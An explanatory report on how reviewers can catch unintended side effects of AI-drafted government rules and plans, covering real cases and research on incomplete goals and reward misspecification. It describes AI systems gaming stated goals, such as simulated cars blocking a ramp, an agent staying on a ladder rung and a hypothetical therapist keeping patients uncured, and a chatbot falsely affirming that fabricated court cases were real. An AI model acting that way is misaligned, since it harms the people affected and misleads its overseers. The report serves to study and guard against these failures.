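# Detecting unintended side effects of AI-generated recommendations before adoption

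## What is checked before an AI recommendation is adopted

Governments and organisations increasingly ask AI systems to draft rules, plans and policy advice. Each such proposal is a recommendation, which people may adopt or reject. Reviewers can first look up its sources, argue against it, prove some of its properties mathematically or test it in a computer model. A screen is any check that a recommendation must pass before adoption.

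Screens work best on known failure modes, which are kinds of harm or error that reviewers have already named and can look for, such as a wrong sum or a citation to a law that does not exist. A recommendation can have none of these and still cause a change that nobody wanted. Such changes are harder to find in advance, and the methods for finding them are less settled.

### How recommendations reach decision-makers

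ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write federal regulations with its own version of Google's Gemini, a large language model (an AI system that generates text). The report was based on department records and interviews with six staff members. The department's rules govern, among other things, aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals.

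In December 2025, more than 100 employees watched a demonstration in which a presenter typed topic keywords into Gemini. It produced a document resembling a Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency proposes to make or change a regulation. One employee recalled that the document lacked the actual regulatory text that would enter the Code of Federal Regulations. The presenter reportedly said that Gemini would do 80 to 90 per cent of the work and staff would do the rest. One staff member took this to mean that the job would become proofreading.

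At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days from an idea to a draft ready for the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations. Generating the draft with Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," Zerzan said, according to the meeting notes. Much of this account relies on such notes and attendees' memories, and the department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. A staff member briefed on the matter also said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, which was unpublished at the time. The article did not identify the rule, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has since been published.

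The department has continued to use AI in rulemaking. In July 2026 its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, told a conference that AI was making rulemaking "faster, more effective", according to Washington Technology's *Transportation looks to AI to accelerate its modernization initiatives* (2026). He gave the example of digesting the tens of thousands of public comments that a complicated rule attracts, which is a smaller job than writing the rule.

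A written policy followed in the U.S. Department of Transportation's Order 1351.41 (2026), which is dated 26 August but still has a placeholder for its effective date. When staff use AI for a final action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. The order does not specify what that employee has to check. It also provides for prompts and outputs to be destroyed automatically after seven days, so staff have to move any official records to a separate system.

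Anyone who reviews an AI-generated draft needs to see the prompts behind it, because language models tend to agree with the person who questions them, and a leading question can produce a one-sided answer. Jordan Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) advises agencies to show the prompts to whoever reviews the output. Ascher, a lawyer at the policy organisation Governing for Impact, has also encouraged members of the public to ask for them. *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, also by Ascher, suggests asking an agency about its prompts, the outputs it received and how its staff validated those outputs. The public usually sees a proposed rule long after drafting begins, and the prompts may be gone by then.

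AI tools can also make many small suggestions instead of a single recommendation. In September 2026 the FAA started using a platform called SMART in the airspace around Washington. It combines 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and staffing, to suggest ways to reduce delays. FAA staff and the local heads of air traffic facilities are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*. A month later, more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause the tool until the agency had answered questions about safety testing and oversight, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*.

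Elsewhere, AI mostly prepares material that officials use to make decisions. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British government tool, Consult, that sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes. The government says the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking it. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI for first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill. If a summary of public responses leaves out an objection, the people who write the rule may never hear of it, even though the summary itself recommends nothing.

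### Side effects and literal satisfaction

An invented hospital makes the central distinction easier to see. It receives 100 referrals a week and treats 80 patients a week, in order of arrival. At the moment 1,440 people are waiting. A patient who joins the list today must wait for the 1,440 people ahead, at 80 a week:

1,440 ÷ 80 = 18 weeks.

Each week 20 more people join the list than leave it, so the wait is about to pass 18 weeks. The managers ask an AI system for a plan in which nobody on the list waits longer than 18 weeks. This is the stated goal, meaning the objective as given to the AI system in words, numbers or a formula.

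The AI system recommends stricter referral criteria, under which the hospital accepts only 80 referrals a week. As many people then join the list as leave it, so the list stays at 1,440 and the wait stays at 18 weeks, which meets the goal. The hospital also refuses 20 people a week, or 1,040 a year.

The managers had wanted patients to get treatment without a long delay. They did not write down that the hospital should avoid shortening the queue by turning patients away, because it seemed too obvious to mention. The intended outcome is what the people who set the goal wanted, including what they left unwritten. Literal satisfaction means meeting the stated goal as written while failing the intended outcome, and the stricter criteria are an instance of it. (Why people so often give AI systems incomplete goals is a subject of its own.)

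A side effect is a change that a recommendation causes outside its stated goal. The 1,040 refusals are a side effect, and so is anything that follows from them, such as extra visits to family doctors or patients who reach the emergency department months later in a worse state.

In this example, the plan has a side effect and also satisfies the goal only literally, but either problem can occur alone. Suppose the hospital opened evening clinics and treated 100 patients a week. Everyone referred would get treatment within 18 weeks, as the managers wanted. But if the nurses for those clinics came from another ward, that ward would run short of staff, which would be a side effect. Suppose instead that the hospital moved every patient who had waited 17 weeks to a second list, named "pending review". Nobody on the first list would wait longer than 18 weeks, so the plan would satisfy the goal literally,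 but nobody would get treatment any sooner. A reviewer who looked only for new harms might well approve this plan, because it would change almost nothing except the paperwork.

Whether something counts as a change depends on the baseline, the situation with which reviewers compare a recommendation's effects. Reviewers often use what would happen without the recommendation. If the hospital did nothing, its list would grow by 1,040 in a year, to 2,480 people, and the wait would reach 31 weeks. It would treat 80 patients a week, or 4,160 a year, with or without the stricter criteria, so the recommendation provides no additional treatment. Instead of everyone on the list waiting longer, 1,040 people would never get onto it. A manager could defend that choice if the people refused were those who needed treatment least, but the stated goal doesn't require the new criteria to identify those people.

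### The main checks

An audit compares the recommendation and the records behind it with set criteria. The auditor checks sources, calculations, legal basis and history, and lists any discrepancies, such as the fabricated references that have appeared in official documents. At the hospital, an auditor would recalculate the 18 weeks and check whether the managers have the power to change the referral criteria.

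In a red-team review, people or AI systems look for ways the recommendation could fail and list them. The results depend heavily on who takes part. A family doctor, for example, would probably ask within minutes where the 20 refused patients are supposed to go. An AI system given the task of finding flaws is called a critic. It reads the text of the recommendation and writes objections.

Formal verification tries to prove that a plan meets a specification within a world model. The specification states precisely which properties the plan must have, and the world model is a simplified description of reality. If the attempt succeeds, it produces a mathematical proof that a computer has checked. For the hospital, the proof would be short. The waiting list starts at 1,440 people, at most 80 join each week and 80 leave, so the list never exceeds 1,440 and the wait never exceeds 18 weeks. This proof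 is valid, but it does not account for the patients who were refused.

A simulation uses a world model and assumptions about how people will behave to project figures over time. If the model contains only the waiting list, the projection is a flat line at 1,440, but if it also includes what happens to the refused patients, the projection may show a rise in emergency admissions.

The stricter criteria could therefore pass an arithmetic audit, a formal proof and a simulation of the list, even if all three were done correctly. A reviewer would object only after thinking about people outside the list.

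Two measures describe how well a review finds flaws. Recall is the share of the real flaws that it finds, and precision is the share of the flaws it reports that are real. Suppose a plan has 10 real flaws and a red team reports 8 flaws, of which 6 are real. Its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent, and its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent. The four flaws it missed stay in the plan, and someone spends an afternoon checking the two false alarms. A team can raise its recall by objecting to nearly everything, but its precision will fall and busy officials may stop reading its reports.

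Precision is easier to measure than recall, since someone can investigate each reported flaw. Measuring recall requires knowing how many real flaws exist, and nobody knows this number for a new recommendation. Researchers instead test reviewers on material with known flaws, often ones the researchers planted. The resulting recall figure applies to the kinds of flaws the researchers thought of.

Ascher argues that agencies should match the review to the damage a mistake could do, with extra review by senior staff where AI shapes the substance of a regulation, and should avoid AI output that takes as much effort to verify as doing the work without AI. A lawyer can confirm that a rule fits one court decision, but will struggle to confirm that it fits all relevant precedent. Side effects raise the same difficulty, because a reviewer can investigate one that somebody has named, but the search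 for others has no natural end point.

Staff time also limits how much can be checked. Ascher says agencies should produce no more AI text than their staff can properly evaluate. According to ProPublica, the Department of Transportation had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys, in about a year up to January 2026.

### Why the checks come before adoption

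An organisation could instead adopt a recommendation, watch the results and correct what goes wrong. This is reasonable when effects appear quickly and are easy to undo. A suggestion to route flights around a storm expires within hours, and staff can do better with the next one. The same reasoning does not apply to the tool itself, which generates thousands of such suggestions and is what the House Democrats wanted to pause.

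The hospital's plan is a poor candidate for this approach. In the first months the managers would see a steady wait of 18 weeks and conclude that the new criteria worked. The people harmed are not on the list, so the waiting time excludes them, and their illnesses may take months to worsen. Reversal also becomes harder with time, because the policy refuses 20 patients a week. If the hospital took them all back after a year, the list would jump from 1,440 to 2,480 and the wait from 18 weeks to 31, and for some patients treatment would come too late to help.

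In 2025, two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, fed descriptions of federal humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked about each, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The chatbot flagged a grant to a whaling museum that had promised an "inclusive and impactful experience". *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts that the department adopted the answers wholesale and cancelled more than 1,400 grants. A federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional in May 2026. It objected mainly to the criterion officials had chosen, a problem that checking ChatGPT's accuracy would not have fixed. But even a brief reading of the answers before adoption would have revealed that the whaling museum's grant had been flagged.

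A drafting error in Estonia's gambling legislation allowed online casinos to avoid tax, costing the state about €2 million a month. Stokel-Walker does not attribute the error to AI. A member of the public found it with a home-made AI tool, and the prime minister has since encouraged parliament to consider using AI to check bills.

American law already requires some checks before a rule is adopted, whether a person or an AI drafts it. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) explains that an agency must generally publish its proposal, take public comments and justify the final version in detail. Courts can later strike down a rule if the agency "entirely" failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, and an overlooked side effect could well meet that test. But a court considers the matter only after someone has noticed the effect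 and sued.

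## How a recommendation can meet its goal and still do harm

The hospital's goal covered waiting times but left out the patients who never reached the list. Most goals are incomplete in a similar way, because nobody can write down everything they care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that an AI system pursuing an incomplete goal as far as it can will, under certain conditions, make things worse without limit, even if it improves them at first.

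In their model, the state of the world consists of several attributes, and people want more of each. True utility measures how good a state is when all the attributes count, so it represents the intended outcome. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The stated goal is a score that counts only some of the attributes. The AI system keeps changing the world to raise this score until it approaches the highest value that the resources allow.

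### An example with three budgets

Suppose a town has £3 million a year to spend on roads, schools and clinics. Let a, b and c be the three amounts in millions, so that a + b + c = 3. The residents' true utility is

ln a + ln b + ln c,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a logarithm, each extra pound does less good than the one before. The logarithm also falls without limit as spending approaches zero, so a town with almost no money for clinics is in a terrible state however good its roads are. The council asks an AI system for a budget but mentions only roads and schools. The stated goal is therefore to make ln a + ln b as large as possible.

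| Roads (a) | Schools (b) | Clinics (c) | Score on the stated goal | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.67 | −0.94 |
| 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.02 | 0.80 | −3.11 |

At the start, the clinics receive four times as much as the roads. Moving money to roads and schools raises true utility, which peaks when each service gets £1 million. After that, the score keeps rising while true utility falls. Once the clinics get less than about £270,000, residents are worse off than they were at the start. The last step in the table raises the score by only 0.12 and lowers true utility by more than 2.

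Early success shows only that whatever the goal omits is not yet scarce. A council that tried the first change would see both the score and the residents' lives improve, and might conclude that the goal was sound, even though the same goal leads the AI system to take away nearly all of the clinics' money.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found this pattern in an example about a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their goal counts only revenue and engagement. True utility rises, levels off and then falls. It ends in a loss whichever two attributes the goal includes.

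### The exact conditions

The theorem concerns states that are both affordable and acceptable. Write U(s) for the true utility of a state s, and C(s) ≤ 0 for the condition that there are enough resources for it. A state is acceptable if U(s) is at least some chosen level u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that U and C are continuous and that both increase whenever any attribute increases. They proved that these two statements are equivalent:

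- For every level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact. Here this means that the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction.
- Take any level u, any omitted attribute, and any continuous goal that increases with the attributes it counts. If the omitted attribute can fall low enough, then full optimisation of the goal eventually brings true utility down to u or lower.

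Since u can be any number, true utility can end up arbitrarily low. Roughly, compactness means that a large enough change in any direction is either infeasible or bad.

The town meets both conditions if its attributes are ln a, ln b and ln c instead of the amounts of money. None of the three can exceed ln 3, because no service can receive more than the whole budget. If true utility has to stay at u or above, none can fall below u − 2 ln 3, because the other two add at most 2 ln 3. The acceptable budgets therefore lie within a bounded region. Without that requirement, ln c can fall without limit as the clinics' money runs out.

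If either condition fails, the incomplete goal may be harmless. Suppose every pound did the same good wherever the town spent it, so that true utility was a + b + c. Moving all the money to the roads would leave true utility at 3. Or suppose the law guaranteed the clinics £500,000. The AI system would then have to stop at 1.25, 1.25 and 0.5, where true utility is −0.25, still better than at the start. A legal minimum can therefore protect something the goal omits, but only if someone thought to set one.

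The main part of the proof starts with the states that are both feasible and acceptable for any given level u of true utility. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest score on the stated goal. Shifting a small amount of resources from the omitted attribute to one that the goal counts gives a new feasible state with a higher score. This new state must be unacceptable, because the first state had the highest score of any feasible, acceptable state. An AI system that pushes the score to its limit will therefore end up outside the acceptable set. For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that if the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete goal that a system can pursue to the limit while true utility keeps returning to u or above.

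This argument applies however the AI system searches, and whether or not it intends to mislead. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) likewise argues that, in machine learning generally, optimising an incomplete criterion can be enough to cause failure without deliberate deception. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to AI systems whose goals cover all the attributes that people care about, and identifies conditions under which such a goal can still be catastrophic.

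Economists call a similar difficulty the principal–agent problem. An employer who can measure only part of the work pays for that part, and employees neglect the rest. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws this parallel and discusses limiting optimisation to reduce the risk. In the town, a limit would mean stopping at an even split, but the score rises smoothly through that point, so it can't be used to tell when to stop.

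### Traffic, lockdowns and insulin

The theorem describes systems that optimise without limit. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested systems of limited and varying ability. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones raise a score. This produces a control policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation. They wrote nine flawed goals for four simulators, trained policies on them, and measured the policies against what they had defined as the true goal. Their largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as their smallest, depending on the simulator.

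In one traffic simulation, self-driving cars had to join a highway from a ramp among cars with simulated human drivers. The researchers wanted short commutes and little acceleration, but the goal they specified used average speed instead of commute time. Smaller neural networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars already on the highway, which were far more numerous, no longer had to make room. Average commute time also rose, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

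The lockdown simulation modelled an epidemic in a population like that of Austin, Texas. Each day the policy could raise, lower or keep the level of social distancing rules on a five-stage scale. Its goal counted harm to health and the economy but omitted political harm. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. They also imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues argued could cause unrest. It is debatable whether this was a failure, because the larger networks did well on health and the economy and did badly only once the researchers added their own measure of political harm.

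The insulin policies chose a dose every five minutes for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Their goal was to minimise a medical risk score that left out the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Even so, the larger network's treatment was more expensive overall, which could make it the wrong plan for a patient who struggles to afford insulin. Two later studies of the same task, discussed below, instead treated cost as the flawed goal and health as the true one. Someone has to decide which of the two is the intended outcome, because simulation cannot determine it.

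In five of the nine cases, true performance fell as the networks grew. In four of those five (three in traffic and the lockdown case), the score on the stated goal jumped at a certain network size and true performance dropped sharply, because the network had switched to a different strategy, such as blocking the ramp. Tests on smaller networks would have given little warning. True performance also fell when the self-driving cars could adjust their acceleration in smaller steps, though the score stayed about the same.

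The type of flaw seems to have mattered. True performance fell with network size in one of the four cases where the goal gave the right measures the wrong weights, and in four of the five where it used a different measure, omitted one or covered only part of the road. Nine cases are too few to support a rule, and one of the goals that appeared harmless, in the video game Riverraid, did harm after longer training. True performance in that game first rose with the score and then declined, much as in the town.

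Checking whether a goal's score usually rises and falls with the intended outcome can miss a bad goal. Pan and colleagues found that this correlation was positive in most cases and often strong. The clear exception was the goal that replaced commute time with speed. A correlation describes the situations that a policy has already encountered, and a more capable policy can reach situations where the correlation no longer holds.

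### Goals that confuse means with ends

A goal can also cause harm if it rewards steps towards an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Officials often set targets for these steps, such as the number of safety inspections, because the outcome is rare or slow to appear. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) showed that even a small reward for such a step can lead to the worst possible result.

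The example has three situations. A system begins in an ordinary situation worth 0. Each time it tries to move on, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate step worth −1. From there, it can stay or continue to the final goal, which is worth a large amount M. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary situation.

If M = 100 and ε = 1/100, a full round lasts 102 periods on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per period. If the stated goal wrongly credits the intermediate step with +5 instead of −1, a twentieth of the final reward, a full round scores 105 in 102 periods, or about 1.03 per period, while staying at the intermediate step scores 5 per period. A system that maximises the stated goal will therefore stay there permanently, with a true result of −1 per period, the lowest the example allows.

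Marklund and colleagues proved that the same happens for any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, as long as M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof covers only this example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the valuable outcome cannot happen often and a system can easily repeat a step that leads towards it but has little value in itself.

In experiments with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to use a ladder to get a key, a system learned its goal from human feedback. That goal rewarded climbing the ladder as well as getting the key, so the system stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar problem with an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. If its goal rewards each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion, it may keep asking patients to resist for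 short periods and never cure them, because a cured patient would stop coming and the rewards would end.

Software that learns a goal from people's choices can easily mistake the means for the end. Someone who orders vegetables instead of ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. This risk matters for any remedy that relies on human feedback.

### Revising the goal over time

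If an AI system could leave every omitted attribute unchanged, it could not raise its score at their expense. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, with a suitably built score, every gain would then be a true gain. In the town, this would mean keeping the clinics at £2 million and dividing the remaining £1 million between roads and schools. The town already divides it equally, which is the best split, so the plan would neither help nor harm. The approach also requires the system to protect many things that nobody has listed, which the two researchers expect to remain difficult.

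They also considered changing the goal as the work proceeds. At regular intervals, people check which attributes would now add the most true utility for the same resources and put those in the goal. The AI system then makes a small change, and people check again. At the start, an extra pound does four times as much good for roads or schools as for clinics, so the goal should mention roads and schools. At an even split, an extra pound does equal good everywhere, and the council should stop. If the town overshot to 1.2 each for roads and schools and 0.6 for clinics, an extra pound would do twice as much good in the clinics, and the goal would have to include them.

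The proof that each step improves true utility relies on several assumptions. People must know which attributes currently matter most, and the AI system must change the world slowly enough for them to react. They must remain able to change the goal or switch the system off. The system must also reduce an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes included in the goal. Without this last assumption, the only safe choice in the model is to switch the system off immediately. If the system can also leave other attributes unchanged, people can reach the best state that the available resources allow by repeatedly letting it increase the most valuable attribute at the expense of the least valuable one.

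Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved these results mathematically but did not test them on a real system. Before adopting a budget, the council would see only forecasts of each state. It could still revise the goal between drafts, but the quality of the revision would depend on the accuracy of the forecasts and on someone remembering to consider the clinics.

### Repairing the goal with human feedback

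People can often recognise a bad result without being able to say what is wrong with the goal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that uses this ability. The software first trains a policy on the stated goal. A judge then compares runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy, an existing and usually imperfect rule for the same task, and says which run is better. The software uses these answers to learn a correction to the goal's score. The correction mainly lowers the score of behaviour that the goal had rated too highly, and changes the rest as little as possible. The software then trains a new policy on the corrected goal and repeats the process. For example, a judge who saw cars blocking the ramp would prefer ordinary driving, and the correction would lower the score for blocking.

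The researchers tested the method on traffic, lockdown and insulin simulations and on a small grid world in which a system waters tomatoes. In all four, the repaired goals produced policies that outperformed the reference policy and matched or outperformed every alternative that learned from feedback, including learning a goal from scratch. Across nine independent runs, the advantage over each alternative was statistically significant at some stage of the process in every setting except traffic.

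In these tests, a computer simulated the human judges by generating answers from the true goal with some random noise. The simulated judges therefore considered every part of the intended outcome, including the political damage from a lockdown, which a human judge might overlook. In the tomato world, performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise, so that a judge who had been right 90 per cent of the time on a given comparison was right only 75 per cent of the time. The method also failed there when it started with a random goal that contained no information about the task. In the insulin setting, the repaired goal stopped working well when a new policy trained on it for much longer than during the repair.

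Even a randomly initialised reference policy gave largely similar results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared whole runs instead of short excerpts to reduce errors in how the software interprets preferences. This may help with the confusion of means and ends, since a whole run is more likely to include the outcome. It does not help if the simulation omits the outcome, as a model of only the waiting list omits what happens to refused patients.

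### Optimising against a range of plausible goals

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the stated goal is imperfect. They consider every goal that has a certain correlation, r, with the stated goal in the situations that a reference policy encounters. They then look for the policy whose worst result across these goals is best, without trying to identify the right goal.

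The calculation amounts to maximising the score on the stated goal minus a penalty for behaving differently from the reference policy. The less the researchers trust the stated goal, the lower they set r and the more weight the penalty gets. That weight, relative to the score, is √(1 − r²)/r, which is about 0.5 for r = 0.9 and 3.2 for r = 0.3.

The table shows results on the true goal. Higher numbers are better, and each setting has its own scale. ORPO is an earlier method that also penalises departures from the reference policy. The last column shows how many of the nine tested values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, led the robust method to do worse than the reference policy.

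| Setting | Reference policy | Robust method | ORPO | Values of r with a worse result than the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −750 | −666 | 7 of 9 |
| Lockdown | −12.0 | −11.0 | −12.8 | 6 of 9 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −48.2 | −49.7 | 6 of 9 |
| Tomatoes | 6.0 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 4 of 9 |

With the chosen values of r, the robust method outperformed the reference policy in all four settings and ORPO in two. ORPO had an unfair advantage because its tuning relied on the true goal, which nobody would know in practice. The robust method also did better than ORPO under the worst of the plausible goals, which is the case it is designed for.

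The last column shows that a poor guess at r often produced a policy worse than the one already in use. The chosen value varied from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. Liu and colleagues selected it by comparing worst-case results and acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best value. The penalty also favours plans that resemble current practice, which makes the method less suitable for judging a major reform.

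Another version assumes that the true goal is a weighted sum of known measures. It did better than the general version in traffic (−675) and in the lockdown setting (−9.9). It also shows which weights would make a policy look worst, which a reviewer could use to find the weak points of a goal. Its worst-case advantage shrank when the evaluation included measures missing from the stated goal, which is the situation of the clinics.

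*Alignment via Generalization* proposes replacing the single goal with a family of goals, each with its own limit on acceptable failure. The council could, for instance, set a minimum standard for every service instead of maximising one total. This would protect the clinics only if somebody included them in the list of services.

### From control policies to written advice

In most of these experiments, a computer trained a policy over many trials to raise one number. A language model that drafts a budget on request has not been trained to raise the council's score, and it has learned from human writing that towns need clinics. If the council asks for better roads and schools, the model may well protect the clinics even though the request doesn't mention them.

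The request is still incomplete. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a prompt as a lossy version of what the user wants. It leaves out, for example, alternatives that the user had already rejected. According to the paper, satisfying a prompt literally has the same structure as the failure that occurs in training. The comparison is reasonable, but the theorem applies only to strong optimisation, and writing a single draft involves little of it.

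That changes if staff generate 500 drafts, score each one in a simulator and keep the best, or if an AI agent edits a plan until its score stops improving. This selection favours drafts that raise the score at the expense of whatever it omits, even if the model never aimed to do so. The official who receives the winning draft sees one reasonable-looking document and cannot tell from the text how extensive the search was.

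None of the experiments described here measured how often a language model's recommendations meet the stated goal but not the intended one. Liu and colleagues came closest when they also applied their method to training a language model on feedback. They used a model with 70 million parameters to provide the flawed goal and one with 8 billion to stand in for the true goal. The true score was 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.32 with the robust method and 16.51 with ORPO. This suggests that such methods can work on language models, but the test did not involve policy advice.

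A reviewer can ask what the stated goal omits and how much worse each omitted outcome could get. It also helps to know how heavily the draft was optimised for that goal. Ascher advises showing reviewers the prompts. Reviewers could also see how many drafts were produced and how one was chosen.

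## Auditing sources, calculations, legal basis and process

An audit begins with the prompts and drafts behind a recommendation. The auditor then traces each factual claim to a source, repeats the calculations, checks the legal authority and finds out who reviewed the text. The auditor records any mismatch as a finding, which someone must resolve before adoption.

### The prompt, the model and the drafts

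The auditor needs the exact prompts, the model's name and version, any documents staff gave it, every draft, and the changes people made by hand, because the final text may not reveal its purpose. In Bellingham, Washington, a city employee asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would favour one software company and exclude another "without explicitly saying so", according to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026). Some of the chatbot's wording appeared unchanged in the document for bidders. The favoured company won the five-year, $2.7 million contract, although its bid was $1 million higher than the runner-up's. In January 2026, it was unclear how much the wording had influenced the result, and the city was starting an independent investigation.

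Prompts can also become evidence in court. In the case over the cancelled humanities grants, the government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. Ascher reports that the court rejected this defence because officials had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

Some cities have rules for recording AI use. The *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* tell staff to log each use of generative AI, cite it, and open a separate account for city work. Washington State guidance says officials should label AI-generated documents, but HeraldNet's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) found no such label on any of the city records that reporters reviewed.

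The fullest public record of this kind comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests for chatbot transcripts to more than 120 local governments. Some refused, and a handful sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, provided all 1,974 sessions from a free ChatGPT account, covering November 2023 to September 2026. The sessions include the drafting of several local laws, which appear in the steps below.

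### Tracing claims to their sources

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026, after Cabinet had approved it. News24 then discovered that some of the research the policy cited did not exist (ITWeb, *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026). At least six of the 67 cited papers were fictitious (Maruccia, *A government used AI to write its AI regulations*, 2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the policy's withdrawal on 26 April. He said the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without verifying them (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

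In allAfrica's *South Africa's AI Policy Cited Fake Research, Created By AI*, Nomalanga Mashinini, a lecturer in cyber law, explains that some of the policy's false references gave journals that do not exist, while others gave real journals that had never published the article. An auditor who only confirms that the journal exists will miss the second type. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* reproduces a list of the false references, including one that places an article about AI law in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, volume 41, issue 2, pages 207 to 217. An auditor can check that reference by looking up those pages in the issue.

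Minister Malatsi said that his office had examined the substance closely but "didn't interrogate the bibliography" because they assumed the work was honest, according to iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026). TechCentral recounts that a Deloitte report for the Australian government passed the firm's own quality checks even though it contained invented references. It also describes an American lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real, and was told they were. Reviewers therefore have to check sources against an independent record, such as the journal's website or the court's database.

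Checking a small sample of references is not enough. If 6 of 67 are fake, a random sample of 10 will include at least one fake about 64 per cent of the time, and a sample of 20 about 89 per cent. If only one is fake, a sample of 10 will include it about 15 per cent of the time. At ten minutes each, checking all 67 would take about 11 hours, which is a small amount of work for a national policy.

Confirming that a source exists is easier than confirming that it supports a claim. In Business Day's *AI policy fiasco shows why oversight matters* (2026), lawyers at Webber Wentzel warn about real cases whose findings are slightly misstated and look correct at first. An auditor can find these errors only by comparing the claim with the cited passage, so each claim should come with a page number. Mashinini points out that the public could not tell which parts of South Africa's draft policy the fake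 sources supported. Deleting six entries from the reference list would not have fixed this. The drafting team had until 30 November to give the minister a new version, which the department hopes to take to Cabinet by March 2027, according to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (2026).

### Recomputing the figures

The auditor recalculates each result using inputs from the original records. Fees, distances and deadlines also need checking, even if they involve no arithmetic, because someone must have had a reason for choosing them.

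In October 2025, ChatGPT wrote rules for Kingsland to stop contaminated water from flowing back into the public supply. The rules charged $25 a year to register each protective device. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* reports that the city's water superintendent, Brian Gaddy, later told Transformer the fee should have been a single payment. Over ten years, the owner of one device would pay $250 instead of $25. Gaddy also did not recognise a $50 inspection fee. An auditor could have found both problems by asking the water department what it meant to charge.

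Another Kingsland ordinance requires small homes to stand at least 152 metres from existing single-family developments. Spell could not remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the distance, according to El País' *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*. An auditor should report a number like this as unexplained, even if it turns out to be reasonable.

### Checking the legal basis

The auditor must also check whether the organisation has the power to carry out the recommendation, whether the text fits existing law, and which procedures the law requires. Kingsland's data centre ordinance had problems with its text and possibly with the procedure. Spell gave ChatGPT rules proposed in another Georgia county and asked for a Kingsland version, which it produced in under a minute. The council passed that version 3–0 in March 2026.

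The ordinance allowed the largest data centres only in "Light Industrial and Heavy Industrial" districts, but Kingsland's code reportedly has no Heavy Industrial district. The ordinance also let the city manager approve alternatives to the required cooling system, a power that Kingsland typically gives to its planning commission or council. Comparing the draft with the city code would have revealed both problems.

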